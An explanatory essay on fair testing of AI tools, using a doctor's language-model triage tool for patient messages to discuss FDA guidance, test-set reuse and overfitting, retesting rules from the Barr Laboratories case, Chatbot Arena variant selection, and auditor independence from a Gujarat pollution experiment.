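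### Freezing the tool and running it once

Before the test, the doctor hands over the exact instructions, any threshold and the dated version of the language model. The quality department keeps a copy and runs the test without her. In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain any difference between the version they tested and the version they release, so that reviewers can tell whether someone adjusted the system based on the test data.

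If the doctor ran the test herself, she might notice a silly mistake in the first 50 messages and change a word in the prompt, as a careful builder normally would. The remaining messages would then test a different tool, and the first 50 would have become development data.

Running each test message once is a fair test if the clinic will also run each message once. A language model can answer the same message differently from one run to the next, but this variation largely averages out over many messages. If the doctor thinks a majority vote over three runs would be safer, the vote becomes part of the tool, and the clinic has to use it too. She can't run the test three times and report the best result. A crash can justify a repeat if the written plan allows for it and the department logs it.

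### Accounting for every message

The quality department should be able to account for every message it drew. Suppose the sample contains 60 urgent messages. The tool returns an error for 4 of them and catches 52 of the other 56. Leaving out the errors gives a sensitivity of 93%, but counting them as misses gives 87%. The patients who sent those four messages still need a reply, so the committee needs both figures. A doctor reporting on her own tool could easily treat the errors as a technical matter and report only the 93%.

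The FDA's draft illustrates the problem with two imaginary phone apps for detecting a skin disease. Both use the same diagnostic model, but app A rejects more photographs as low quality. App A then looks more accurate, although some of the photographs it rejected were merely difficult. The FDA suggests reporting the share of rejected cases and recalculating the result with all of them counted as errors.

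Under the draft, manufacturers may also clean the data they use for development, for example by removing incomplete records, but should process test data only as the finished system would. A message that breaks off mid-sentence therefore stays in the test. Some exclusions happen before anyone draws a sample. Chalkidou and colleagues note that an image archive may keep only the last of several attempts at a scan, which makes the stored images look cleaner than those a clinic produces.

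### What the FDA recommends on composition

The FDA's most specific advice about which cases to include is in its 2022 guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities on radiology images. The FDA wants the test set to represent the patients the software is meant for, and accepts consecutive cases from each hospital as a way to do this. Manufacturers may add abnormal cases, though the results may then not hold for ordinary patients. They may also add cases known to challenge clinicians, such as small polyps in the colon. But the FDA considers it inappropriate to add cases because of how the device performed on them.

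Radiologists knew that small polyps were hard to see before anyone ran the software, so a manufacturer can add them to the test without knowing how its own product will do. But if the manufacturer first runs its software on 500 small polyps and then adds 100 that the software found, the test looks harder while the score goes up. Adding only polyps that the software missed would be just as misleading, because it would lower the score.

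The FDA's 2025 draft guidance covers AI devices in general. It asks manufacturers to show that they kept the test data away from the people developing the system. The data should generally come from sites that weren't involved in development. The FDA thinks a single site is usually not enough to show that the data are representative, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites or health systems may be appropriate.

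The doctor's committee wants to know how the tool will do in its own clinic, so messages from three distant hospitals would be irrelevant. Those messages would matter if another hospital wanted to adopt the tool.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put finishing it on the agency's second-priority list, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it has since moved up to the top priorities for fiscal 2027. Even final guidance only makes recommendations, but some narrower rules are binding. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) explains that makers of certain image analysers, including those for breast cancer and lung nodules, must describe test methods that they specified in advance and include enough cases from important groups of patients.

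Tools built on language models raise a further difficulty because people can type anything into them. In an August discussion paper on such devices, FDA (2026) accepts that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" (quoted in DHInsights). AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes the proposed alternative as a competency assessment, which combines benchmark tests outside the clinic with clinical confirmation. The doctor's tool is a relatively easy case because it gives only two possible answers and the committee needs only a fair sample of the messages that patients really send.

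### Do builders know best where a system fails?

The doctor could object that a records clerk doesn't know where to look for failures. After months of watching the tool fail, she knows that it has trouble with messages that open with a prescription query and mention chest pain in the last line. A random sample of 200 messages might not include any like that.

The builder is right about that, and excluding her would waste some of the best knowledge available. But she knows only the failures she has noticed, and she has probably fixed many of them. The experiments on software testing also suggest that builders mostly check what they already expected. Even a complete list of weaknesses wouldn't show how often patients run into them, which is what the committee most needs to know.

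I think it's best for the builder to suggest kinds of message and for someone else to find the examples. If she supplies the messages herself, she probably already knows how the tool handles them, so she would be choosing cases by the tool's performance, which the FDA advises against. She should also give the committee a list of every failure she knows about. The committee can just read the list, so it doesn't need a score.

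### A test in two parts

The committee can use both kinds of knowledge if it divides the test into two parts. Someone other than the doctor draws a representative sample, which supplies the headline figure. Anyone with relevant experience can contribute to a separate set of hazardous cases. The FDA's detection guidance suggests something similar, with separate results for an enriched collection and for consecutive cases.

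Nurses will remember near misses, and the hospital's incident reports will contain others. Patients can show how people write when they're ill, which staff tend to overlook. Someone on dialysis might write "couldn't get in on Tuesday because of the snow" without saying that they missed a treatment that keeps them alive. The set should also include harmless messages that sound alarming, such as "this cough is killing me", because evaluators can't measure false alarms without them. If real examples are too rare, clinicians can write some, but the report should identify those cases. In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers who use artificial data to explain how they made it and why it is suitable.

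The two results should never be combined into one average. Suppose the tool catches 53 of 60 urgent messages in the representative sample (88%) and 24 of 40 in the hazard set (60%). The combined rate is 77%, which doesn't describe the tool's performance in the clinic or on hazardous messages. The combined rate would also change if someone added 40 more hazardous messages, and the doctor could raise it by suggesting dangers she knew the tool could handle.

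The 60% doesn't mean that the tool's miss rate in the clinic is 40%, because the hazard set doesn't contain messages in the proportions the clinic receives them. The committee should go through the set message by message and ask what would have happened to each patient. It can decide beforehand that certain misses will block adoption until the doctor fixes the tool or the clinic finds another way to protect those patients.

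### The Challenge Dataset

*The Challenge Dataset*, by Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, describes an evaluation at Trillium Health Partners, a health system in Mississauga, Ontario. Trillium was considering software that sorts chest X-rays so that radiologists see the abnormal ones first. The software's maker reported a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 93%. The researchers tested it on 410 of Trillium's own X-rays, along with three classifiers they had trained on public image collections for comparison.

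Of the 410 images, 250 were meant to show how the software would perform on ordinary patients. The researchers chose the other 160 because they were difficult to read or showed a dangerous condition, mostly by searching radiologists' reports for words such as "suboptimal" and "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung). Forty showed collapsed lungs, half of them with a chest tube in place. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so a classifier may have learned to recognise the tube instead of the collapse.

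The company's software did much worse than reported on the ordinary images, and worse still on three of the difficult groups:

| Images | Number | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 250 | 75% | 67% to 82% |
| Critical findings | 40 | 53% | 36% to 69% |
| Unusual findings | 20 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| Only one finding | 20 | 50% | 27% to 73% |

Specificity on the ordinary images was 83%.

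In the most striking failure, all four classifiers missed an obvious case of air trapped in the middle of the chest, which can indicate a surgical emergency. A single image has little effect on an average, but Sanayei and colleagues thought an error this serious might justify retraining the software or changing the plans for using it.

The study has weaknesses that affect how to interpret the drop from 96% to 75%. The company's software looks for ten kinds of abnormality, while the hospital wanted it to flag any abnormality. Some of the misses may therefore be abnormalities it was never built to find. That is a good reason for the hospital to hesitate, but it doesn't prove the company's figure was wrong.

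The 250 ordinary images were the most recent ones, although the researchers called them random. The FDA's advice allows consecutive images, but at roughly 40,000 studies a year, 250 may represent only a few days' work, and one unusual week could have shifted the result. A random draw from the whole year would have taken little more effort.

All four classifiers did badly on the difficult groups, which suggests that such images are hard for this kind of software. The only normal X-rays in the difficult set were 20 poor-quality images, so the set provides little evidence about false alarms.

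The researchers also set a lower minimum acceptable sensitivity for critical findings (80%) than for ordinary images (85%) because they expected the critical ones to be harder. A committee thinking mainly about harm might well set the higher minimum for critical findings.

The company had no role in the design or analysis, and the hospital ran the test with modest effort. The 410 images were about 1% of a year's studies. Sanayei and colleagues estimated that radiologists who flagged suitable cases during normal work would collect over 80% of them in six months and 96% in a year.

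### How many cases are enough?

If the tool catches all 60 urgent messages in the representative sample, its measured sensitivity is 100%, but its true miss rate could still be nearly 5%.

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n urgent messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

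Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

If the tool misses none of n urgent messages, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate at about 3/n. For 60 urgent messages, that is 5% (the exact figure is 4.9%). To show with the same confidence that the tool misses fewer than 1% of urgent messages, the committee would need about 300 without a single miss. If 2% of messages are urgent, the committee would have to read about 15,000 messages to find that many.

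The doctor's original test had only 20 urgent messages. A tool that misses 12% of urgent messages would still catch all 20 about 8% of the time, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence.

The rule applies only to a random sample. Sixty perfect answers on messages the doctor chose, or on the hazard set, provide little evidence about the miss rate in the clinic. The messages should also come from different patients. If 60 messages come from 15 people, the tool's results on one person's messages may be correlated, which would make the true uncertainty larger than the rule gives. In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to allow for such repeats when they calculate confidence intervals.

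Most tools miss some abnormal cases, and the closer such a tool's true performance is to the pass mark, the more test cases are needed. Sanayei and colleagues calculated how many abnormal images a hospital needs for an 80% chance of confirming that a system with a true sensitivity of 95% exceeds a given minimum. It needs 37 to confirm a sensitivity above 80%, 68 for 85%, and 203 for 90%. A committee that wants a demanding pass mark should check whether it can run a large enough test before setting the mark.

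### Closed test platforms

Builders can't tune a system to test cases they haven't seen. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* warns that developers can optimise generative models for a particular benchmark at the expense of other tasks and data, and publishing the test messages would encourage this. Privacy is another reason for hospitals not to send patient records to every company that wants to try its product.

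A closed test platform deals with both problems by having the hospital, or another host, keep the cases and the right answers on its own computers. The builder submits a frozen version of the system, the host runs it, and the builder receives only summary results. The Canadian test worked partly like this, since the company's software ran in a test environment at the hospital.

The doctor's tool doesn't fit this arrangement neatly. It consists of her instructions and a commercial language model, and if the model runs on the vendor's servers, every test message leaves the hospital. Although the platform hides the messages from the doctor, the vendor could keep them and use them to train its next model. The hospital could run a copy of a model on its own machines, but that would test her tool only if the clinic used the same copy. Otherwise the hospital has to rely on a contract that forbids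 the vendor from storing the messages, and it can't easily check whether the vendor complies.

A builder who can't see the cases also can't challenge a wrong label. The host could offer an appeal in which new graders recheck a random mix of the tool's hits and misses, without knowing which are which. This would correct labeling errors that helped the tool as well as those that hurt it. The doctor can learn from the hazard set instead. Showing her those messages after the test doesn't affect the headline figure, but the committee will need new ones for the next test.

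Keeping the test cases secret does not fix a poor selection. If the host uses whatever messages were easiest to export, every builder who submits a tool will get a misleading score and be unable to see why. The host should therefore publish its sampling frame, how it drew the cases and how many it excluded, which it can do without revealing any messages. It also needs to limit how often a builder can submit, because builders can gradually learn what is in the test even from summary scores.

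## When may a system be tested again after a failure or a change?

Suppose the committee requires the doctor's message-sorting tool to catch at least 95 of 100 urgent messages, which the records office has drawn at random. The tool catches 91, and the doctor asks for another test. If she thinks the tool was unlucky, she wants to run it again unchanged. If she has rewritten the prompt, she wants to show that the repair worked. The committee may also want to know whether her repair broke anything else. These retests need different cases and prove different things:

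| Reason for the retest | Cases to use | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The tool may have been unlucky | New random cases, counted together with the old ones | The tool's accuracy, more precisely than before |
| The builder has repaired a fault | The cases the tool missed, plus new cases of the same kind that the builder hasn't seen | The repair works on that kind of case |
| A change may have caused damage | All the old cases, including those the tool got right | The change did no damage on those cases |

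A repaired tool is a new tool, so its overall accuracy figure has to come from a new random sample.

After the doctor adds an instruction about anti-rejection drugs, the tool flags the message it had missed from the transplant patient who had run out of white capsules. This proves very little, because the doctor wrote the instruction with that message in front of her. The nurses could look for 20 other messages from patients who had run out of a drug they can't safely stop, such as a steroid or an epilepsy medicine. If the tool catches all 20, its miss rate on such messages could still be as high as 14%.

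The new instruction might also make the tool flag people who have run out of vitamins, or miss a chest pain it used to catch. The old messages can help check for this even though the doctor has seen them. If the tool now gets a message wrong that it used to get right, that is a warning sign no matter who chose the message. Finding no new errors is weaker evidence, because she may have kept adjusting the prompt until the tool got the old messages right.

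### Repeating a test until the tool passes

Suppose the tool's true sensitivity is 90%, so it ought to fail. Each test uses 100 new urgent messages, and the tool passes if it misses five or fewer. The binomial distribution puts the chance of that at 5.8%. The chance of passing at least one of k tests is then:

1 − (1 − 0.058)ᵏ

The chance that an inadequate tool passes at least one test is 26% for five tests and 45% for ten. If the tool is tested ten times and the committee sees only a test that it passed, the committee will approve an inadequate tool nearly half the time.

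The doctor could do this in good faith, changing the prompt before each test and believing that she has repaired the tool. If none of her ten changes makes any difference, the chance of a pass is still 45%. The committee should therefore count every attempt, including those on versions she describes as new.

Refusing every retest would be too strict, though. A tool with a true sensitivity of 97% would fail this test about 8% of the time. For an unchanged tool, the committee can allow a second test of 100 new messages and require it to catch 190 of all 200:

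| Rule | Chance that a 90% tool passes | Chance that a 97% tool passes |
|---|---|---|
| One test only | 5.8% | 92% |
| A second test after a failure, ignoring the first | 11.2% | 99% |
| A second test after a failure, counting all 200 messages | 6.0% | 98% |

Counting everything gives the good tool most of the benefit of a second chance and gives the bad one almost nothing.

The results from before and after a repair can't be combined, because they belong to different versions of the tool. The committee could raise the pass mark instead. If the tool must catch 97 of 100 cases, a tool whose sensitivity remains 90% has less than a 4% chance of passing at least one of five tests. But a tool with a true sensitivity of 97% would fail about one test in three, so the committee would need larger tests to be fair to good tools.

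### Why reusing the same cases is a different problem

Every score is a fair estimate if each test uses new messages. Ten scores from a 90% tool will average about 90%, and anyone who sees all ten can tell that the one pass was luck. If the doctor keeps improving her tool against the same 100 messages, the later scores will tend to be too high, and averaging them won't correct this.

The problem is obvious if she can read the nine messages that the tool missed, because she can write an instruction for each and score 100. But it can also happen if she sees only the total, through what researchers call adaptive overfitting. She changes a sentence, the score rises from 91 to 92, and she keeps the change. Another change lowers the score, so she undoes it. After a few dozen rounds she has collected the wordings that happen to suit these 100 messages.

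Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the effect on data with nothing in it to learn. They generated 20,000 artificial cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half the cases for training and kept the other half back for testing, as a holdout set. Their imaginary analyst looked for measurements that seemed related to the label in the training half, and kept only those that showed the same relationship in the holdout set. A classifier built from 500 of these measurements scored over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was still 50%.

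### Testing into compliance

Drug manufacturers have a strong incentive to repeat failed tests, because a failure can mean throwing away a whole batch. In 1992 the US government asked a court to suspend or recall many products of Barr Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs, partly because of how the company handled failed tests. Judge Alfred Wolin's 1993 decision in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, sets out when a company may test again.

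Wolin required an investigation before any retest. A bad result can come from a laboratory error, such as a miscalculation, from a production mistake, such as a worker adding too little of an ingredient, or from a production process that is wrong even when everyone follows it. If the laboratory made the error, a retest replaces the spoiled result. If the investigation is inconclusive, the company may retest more extensively. But if the fault lies in production, the first result was genuine, and the ruling forbids further retests for the purpose of "testing a product into compliance".

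Barr had a fixed rule for inconclusive cases. Two more analysts retested the same sample, and Barr released the batch if both new results passed and the average of all three did too. Suppose a drug must contain between 90% and 110% of the labelled dose, and the results are 89%, 91% and 91%. The average is just over 90%, so Barr's rule would release the batch. Wolin rejected the rule because the right number of retests depends on the history of the product and the batch. An FDA inspector had testified that five passes out of six couldn't overcome an unexplained failure, though seven out of eight possibly could. Wolin also required companies to decide in advance when testing ends, and to reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory then.

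Two other parts of the ruling would apply well to AI. A company can't drop a failing result from its validation studies just because a later test passed. It also can't take a new sample from the batch just because it suspects the first one was unrepresentative.

The government's position implied that one bad tablet in a million tested would condemn a batch, which Wolin called extreme. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Orders Drug Recall at Barr Laboratories* (1993), he ordered Barr to recall batches of seven medicines and to stop distributing others until it had completed studies of its manufacturing process, but refused to shut the company down temporarily. A later court order, described by the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, required Barr to report every failing result to the FDA unless it had clearly documented a laboratory error.

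The FDA's current guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), similarly tells companies not to blame the laboratory until an investigation has clearly established what went wrong there. Companies must investigate even if they have already rejected the batch, since the same fault may affect other batches. An analyst who spills a sample shouldn't finish the test just to see how it comes out.

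For the doctor's tool, the equivalent of a laboratory error would be a fault in the test itself, such as the quality department's script cutting off the last line of every message, or someone running the wrong version of the prompt. The department can then cancel the result and run the same 100 messages again, provided the doctor hasn't seen them. If the test ran correctly and the tool misread nine messages, running it again is testing into compliance. If the doctor says the sample was unusually difficult, she needs evidence of a mistake in how it was drawn, such as a missing month.

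Under the drug rules, only a failure triggers an investigation, and this weakness matters more for AI. If a faulty script makes the tool look better, the tool will pass and nobody will look for the fault. The quality department should therefore run the same checks after a pass as after a failure, and should choose them before it knows the result.

### The FDA's controls on reusing test data

Collecting new cases is expensive, so builders want to use old ones again. In its 2022 guidance on radiology detection software, the FDA discourages this, but lists controls for companies that do it anyway:

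- The company draws the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time.
- It retires images from outdated equipment or methods.
- It sets a small, fixed limit on how many times it can use each case.
- It keeps a firewall between the test data and everyone outside the team that runs the official tests, especially the software's developers, who may see only summary results.
- It keeps a log of every use, with the person, the test conditions and the summary result.

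The log is part of an audit trail that also covers results the company never reported to the FDA, so a reviewer can see how many attempts came before a pass. The company should also report results for reused and new cases separately. Suppose the tool catches 48 of 50 reused urgent messages but 42 of 50 new ones. The gap suggests that the builder has tuned the tool to the old messages, though with numbers this small it could be partly luck.

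Random draws help only if the pool is large. Two random draws of 100 cases from a pool of 1,000 share about 10 cases, but two draws from a pool of 200 share about 50. If 2% of the clinic's messages are urgent, someone has to read about 50,000 messages to build a pool of 1,000 urgent ones. These controls therefore suit a company with a big image archive better than a single clinic. The clinic can still keep a log and a firewall, which require few resources.

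The guidance covers only this one kind of radiology software. The FDA also doesn't say what number a "small, fixed limit" should be.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to answer many questions from the same test cases without giving much away. The builder has a training set, which she can study freely, and a computer program guards the holdout set. For the doctor, the training set would be the messages she used to develop her prompt. Each time she has a new version, the program does the following:

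1. It calculates the version's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the gap between the scores with a threshold, such as one percentage point, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, it gives her the training score. She could have calculated this herself, so she learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, the version has probably overfitted to the training set. The program gives her the holdout score with some random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
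5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering, and she needs a new holdout set.

The noise prevents her from working out how the tool did on any particular message. The budget limits how often she can learn something substantial about the holdout.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. The host first chooses a margin of error and a confidence level. If the holdout is large enough, then with that confidence every answer given before the budget runs out will be within the margin of the true value, even if the builder chooses each question after studying all earlier answers. But the holdout must be a random sample of the cases the system will face, so the method can't correct a biased selection.

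It can be hard to get a large enough holdout set. If the host wants 95% confidence that 100 answers are all within five points of the truth, with a budget of ten, the constants in the proof require about 55 million holdout cases. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones with 10,000 holdout cases. The program still prevented the false 63%, and when they added some measurements that really were related to the label, the analyst could still build a good classifier. But a clinic with 100 urgent messages has far fewer cases than anyone has shown the method to work with.

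A simpler method called the Ladder reveals less about the test cases than an ordinary scoreboard. The host releases a new score only if it is a statistically significant improvement on the participant's previous best. Otherwise, the participant sees the old best score again. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes this method and reports tests of it on simulated attacks.

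### How much overfitting happens in practice?

Repeated testing may be less dangerous than the theory suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examines 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. Kaggle divides each test set into two parts. Participants can submit repeatedly and see their scores on the public part throughout the competition. The private part decides the winner, and participants see their scores on it only at the end. If they had overfitted to the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public ones.

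Mostly they weren't. In 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the average gap was usually within two points and about as likely to favour one part as the other. In the four with the most submissions, the gap was about one point or less even among the top tenth of entries. Five competitions had larger gaps, but each had a very small test set or a split that wasn't properly random. One had 90 public test cases, and another used brain recordings from seven people.

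*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) also reports a fairly reassuring result. In automated searches for a model's best settings, about 60% of runs showed no overfitting to the data used to choose those settings, though about 40% showed some.

One reason Dwork's analyst did so much worse than the Kaggle participants is that the analyst checked thousands of separate measurements against the holdout and built the classifier from the answers, while a Kaggle participant gets one number per submission. *The Ladder* (2015), which introduced the method, offers another explanation. People who use a test set only to see whether their latest version clearly beats their previous best are more or less following the Ladder's rule already, so they learn little about the individual cases.

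Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reusing test data make machine learning more reliable. They think differences between the test data and the real world may be a more pressing problem. They seem right about large public competitions. But they suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. The doctor's test has 100 urgent messages, so it looks much more like the five exceptions than a typical competition.

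A national screening programme with tens of thousands of cases could therefore probably reuse its test set several times if builders saw only a total score. The clinic should not retest with the same messages once the doctor has adjusted the tool in response to the result. If a builder can see which cases the system got wrong, a large test set gives much less protection, because she can write instructions specifically for those cases.

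### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Builders can also use repeated testing to choose which system to release. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of language models, run by LMArena. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The votes determine each model's score.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants on the site under false names, then published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The study found no academic laboratory testing unreleased variants.

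Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could matter. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the advantage of choosing the best of many variants, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

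LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena points out that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to fade as new users vote on the released model. The identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. LMArena adds that any company may test variants, that it published its policy in March 2024, and that helping companies find their best model is good.

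However, choosing the best score is misleading because the scores are noisy. If a company submitted 27 identical copies, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, the luckiest would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena is right that new votes would gradually remove this error. But nobody adds new messages to the doctor's test after she picks her best prompt, so a lucky score there is never corrected.

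Fresh votes also don't show how many variants did badly, since a company can hide the scores of every variant it doesn't release. The programmer Simon Willison criticised LMArena's first replies on social media for not addressing this. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing all scores permanently and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena made a milder promise: if a company tests more than 10 variants at once, it will mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes.

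Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena is defending its main product. The hospital committee can ask the doctor how many versions she tested and see all their scores without settling how many points the practice is worth.

### Planning changes in advance

An AI system can also change after it has passed. A medical device manufacturer might put off useful improvements if it had to apply to the FDA again for each significant update. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. Once the FDA has authorised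 the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

A predetermined change control plan sets the pass mark in advance for a series of future versions. *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), by the law firm King & Spalding, summarizes the previous version of the guidance. Under that version, the manufacturer has to validate the entire device after each change, not only the part it altered. The plan should also cover how the manufacturer will monitor the device in use and, where applicable, how it will return to an earlier version. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules and may need a new application.

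A failed test blocks a change only if the failure is "unresolvable". A failure doesn't count as unresolvable if the manufacturer's analysis shows that its cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable because a broken script can make a test fail, but it also lets the builder excuse its own failures, much as Barr could blame its laboratory. The FDA's rule for drug testing, which requires a company to clearly establish the error before discarding the result, would be a sensible safeguard here too.

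### When the supplier changes the model

A change control plan works best when the manufacturer decides what to change and when. The doctor controls her prompt but not the commercial language model that the tool uses. If the supplier replaces that model, the old test result is for a version of the tool that no longer exists.

If the supplier offers dated versions, she should use one of those instead of whichever version is newest. The hospital should also ask for a contract that requires the supplier to give notice before withdrawing a version, with enough time to test the replacement. During the notice period, the quality department can run both versions on the same recent messages, which clinicians should label beforehand, as in the first test.

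The department should compare the answers message by message as well as in total. Suppose the old version catches 90 of 100 urgent messages and the new one catches 91. The new version may have caught seven messages that the old one missed and missed six that the old one caught. If those six all concern children with a fever, the committee may not want the new version yet. Some answers will differ by chance from one run to the next. Running the old version twice shows how many differences to expect when nothing has changed.

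Even if the new version catches all 90 of the urgent messages that the old one caught, by the rule of three it could still miss up to about 3% of such messages in future.

A supplier may change a model without telling anyone. To detect this, the quality department can run a fixed set of messages every week and look for an unusual number of changed answers. It can reuse the same messages as long as the doctor doesn't adjust the prompt to suit them, because it is checking whether the tool has changed, not how accurate it is. If unusually many answers change, the department needs a new random sample to find out whether the tool has become better or worse.

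The hospital also needs to decide what to do if the new version fails and the supplier has already withdrawn the old one. Unlike a manufacturer with its own model, it can't go back to the earlier version. Nurses would have to read every message themselves until a replacement passes, so the clinic should make sure it has enough staff to do that before it comes to depend on the tool.

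## What makes an outside verifier independent in practice?

If the hospital committee doesn't want to rely on its own staff, it can pay an outside firm to test the doctor's message-sorting tool. The firm has no ties to the doctor, but it wants more work from hospitals, and hospitals that build their own tools may prefer a firm that tends to pass those tools. The best evidence on how much this pressure matters comes from factory pollution in India.

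### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, but each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state's pollution regulator, which can fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off.

The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

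Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They picked about half at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and a small profit.
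- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges also backchecked a sample of those plants, without telling the auditors that this might happen. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, and 73% of their readings fell just below it. In the backchecks, 59% of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

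The reform cut such false readings by about 80%, but 39% of the reformed auditors' soot and dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't be explained only by more honest firms joining the scheme. Real pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

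Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. A well-paid auditor might still take a bribe if nobody checked its readings, and an auditor that needed plants to rehire it would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

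### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. The most useful lesson for AI is probably that certification, rotation and the threat of disqualification didn't produce honest readings in Gujarat while the client chose and paid the auditor. All three safeguards are commonly proposed for AI evaluators.

Backchecks are harder to copy in AI testing. Two teams that measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but the result of an AI test also depends on which cases the tester picked and who decided the right answers. Suppose an outside firm labels 200 patient messages, and a second team relabels a random 40. If the firm got 10 labels wrong, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of them is among the 40. Relabeling a sample takes little work and can catch careless or dishonest grading.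 But it wouldn't reveal that the firm had taken all 200 messages from a folder the doctor had tidied, so the second team should also draw some messages of its own from the full list.

The plants knew when auditors were coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day. An AI builder could similarly give the verifier a more cautious version of the system than its customers get. A verifier can guard against this by also testing the product unannounced, as an ordinary customer.

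Two other differences make independent evaluation harder for AI. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms in the experiment, while few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models. The Gujarat regulator also had the utilities of about 10% of the plants disconnected in the year before the study. Better reporting probably reduced pollution because a bad report could have serious consequences for a plant. A hospital committee can refuse to adopt a tool, but a critical report on a company's AI model may have no such consequence.

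### Embedded evaluators at AI companies

The leading AI companies have recently begun letting outside evaluators work inside them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in September 2026 promised a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same.

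In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started to receive this access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Embedded evaluators can see far more than outsiders usually do. But the companies chose them, so the arrangement is weak on evaluator selection, the first condition that the Gujarat reform changed.

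### Appointment and payment

Leading AI developers usually invite or hire their evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

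A developer can also turn an evaluator away. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute.

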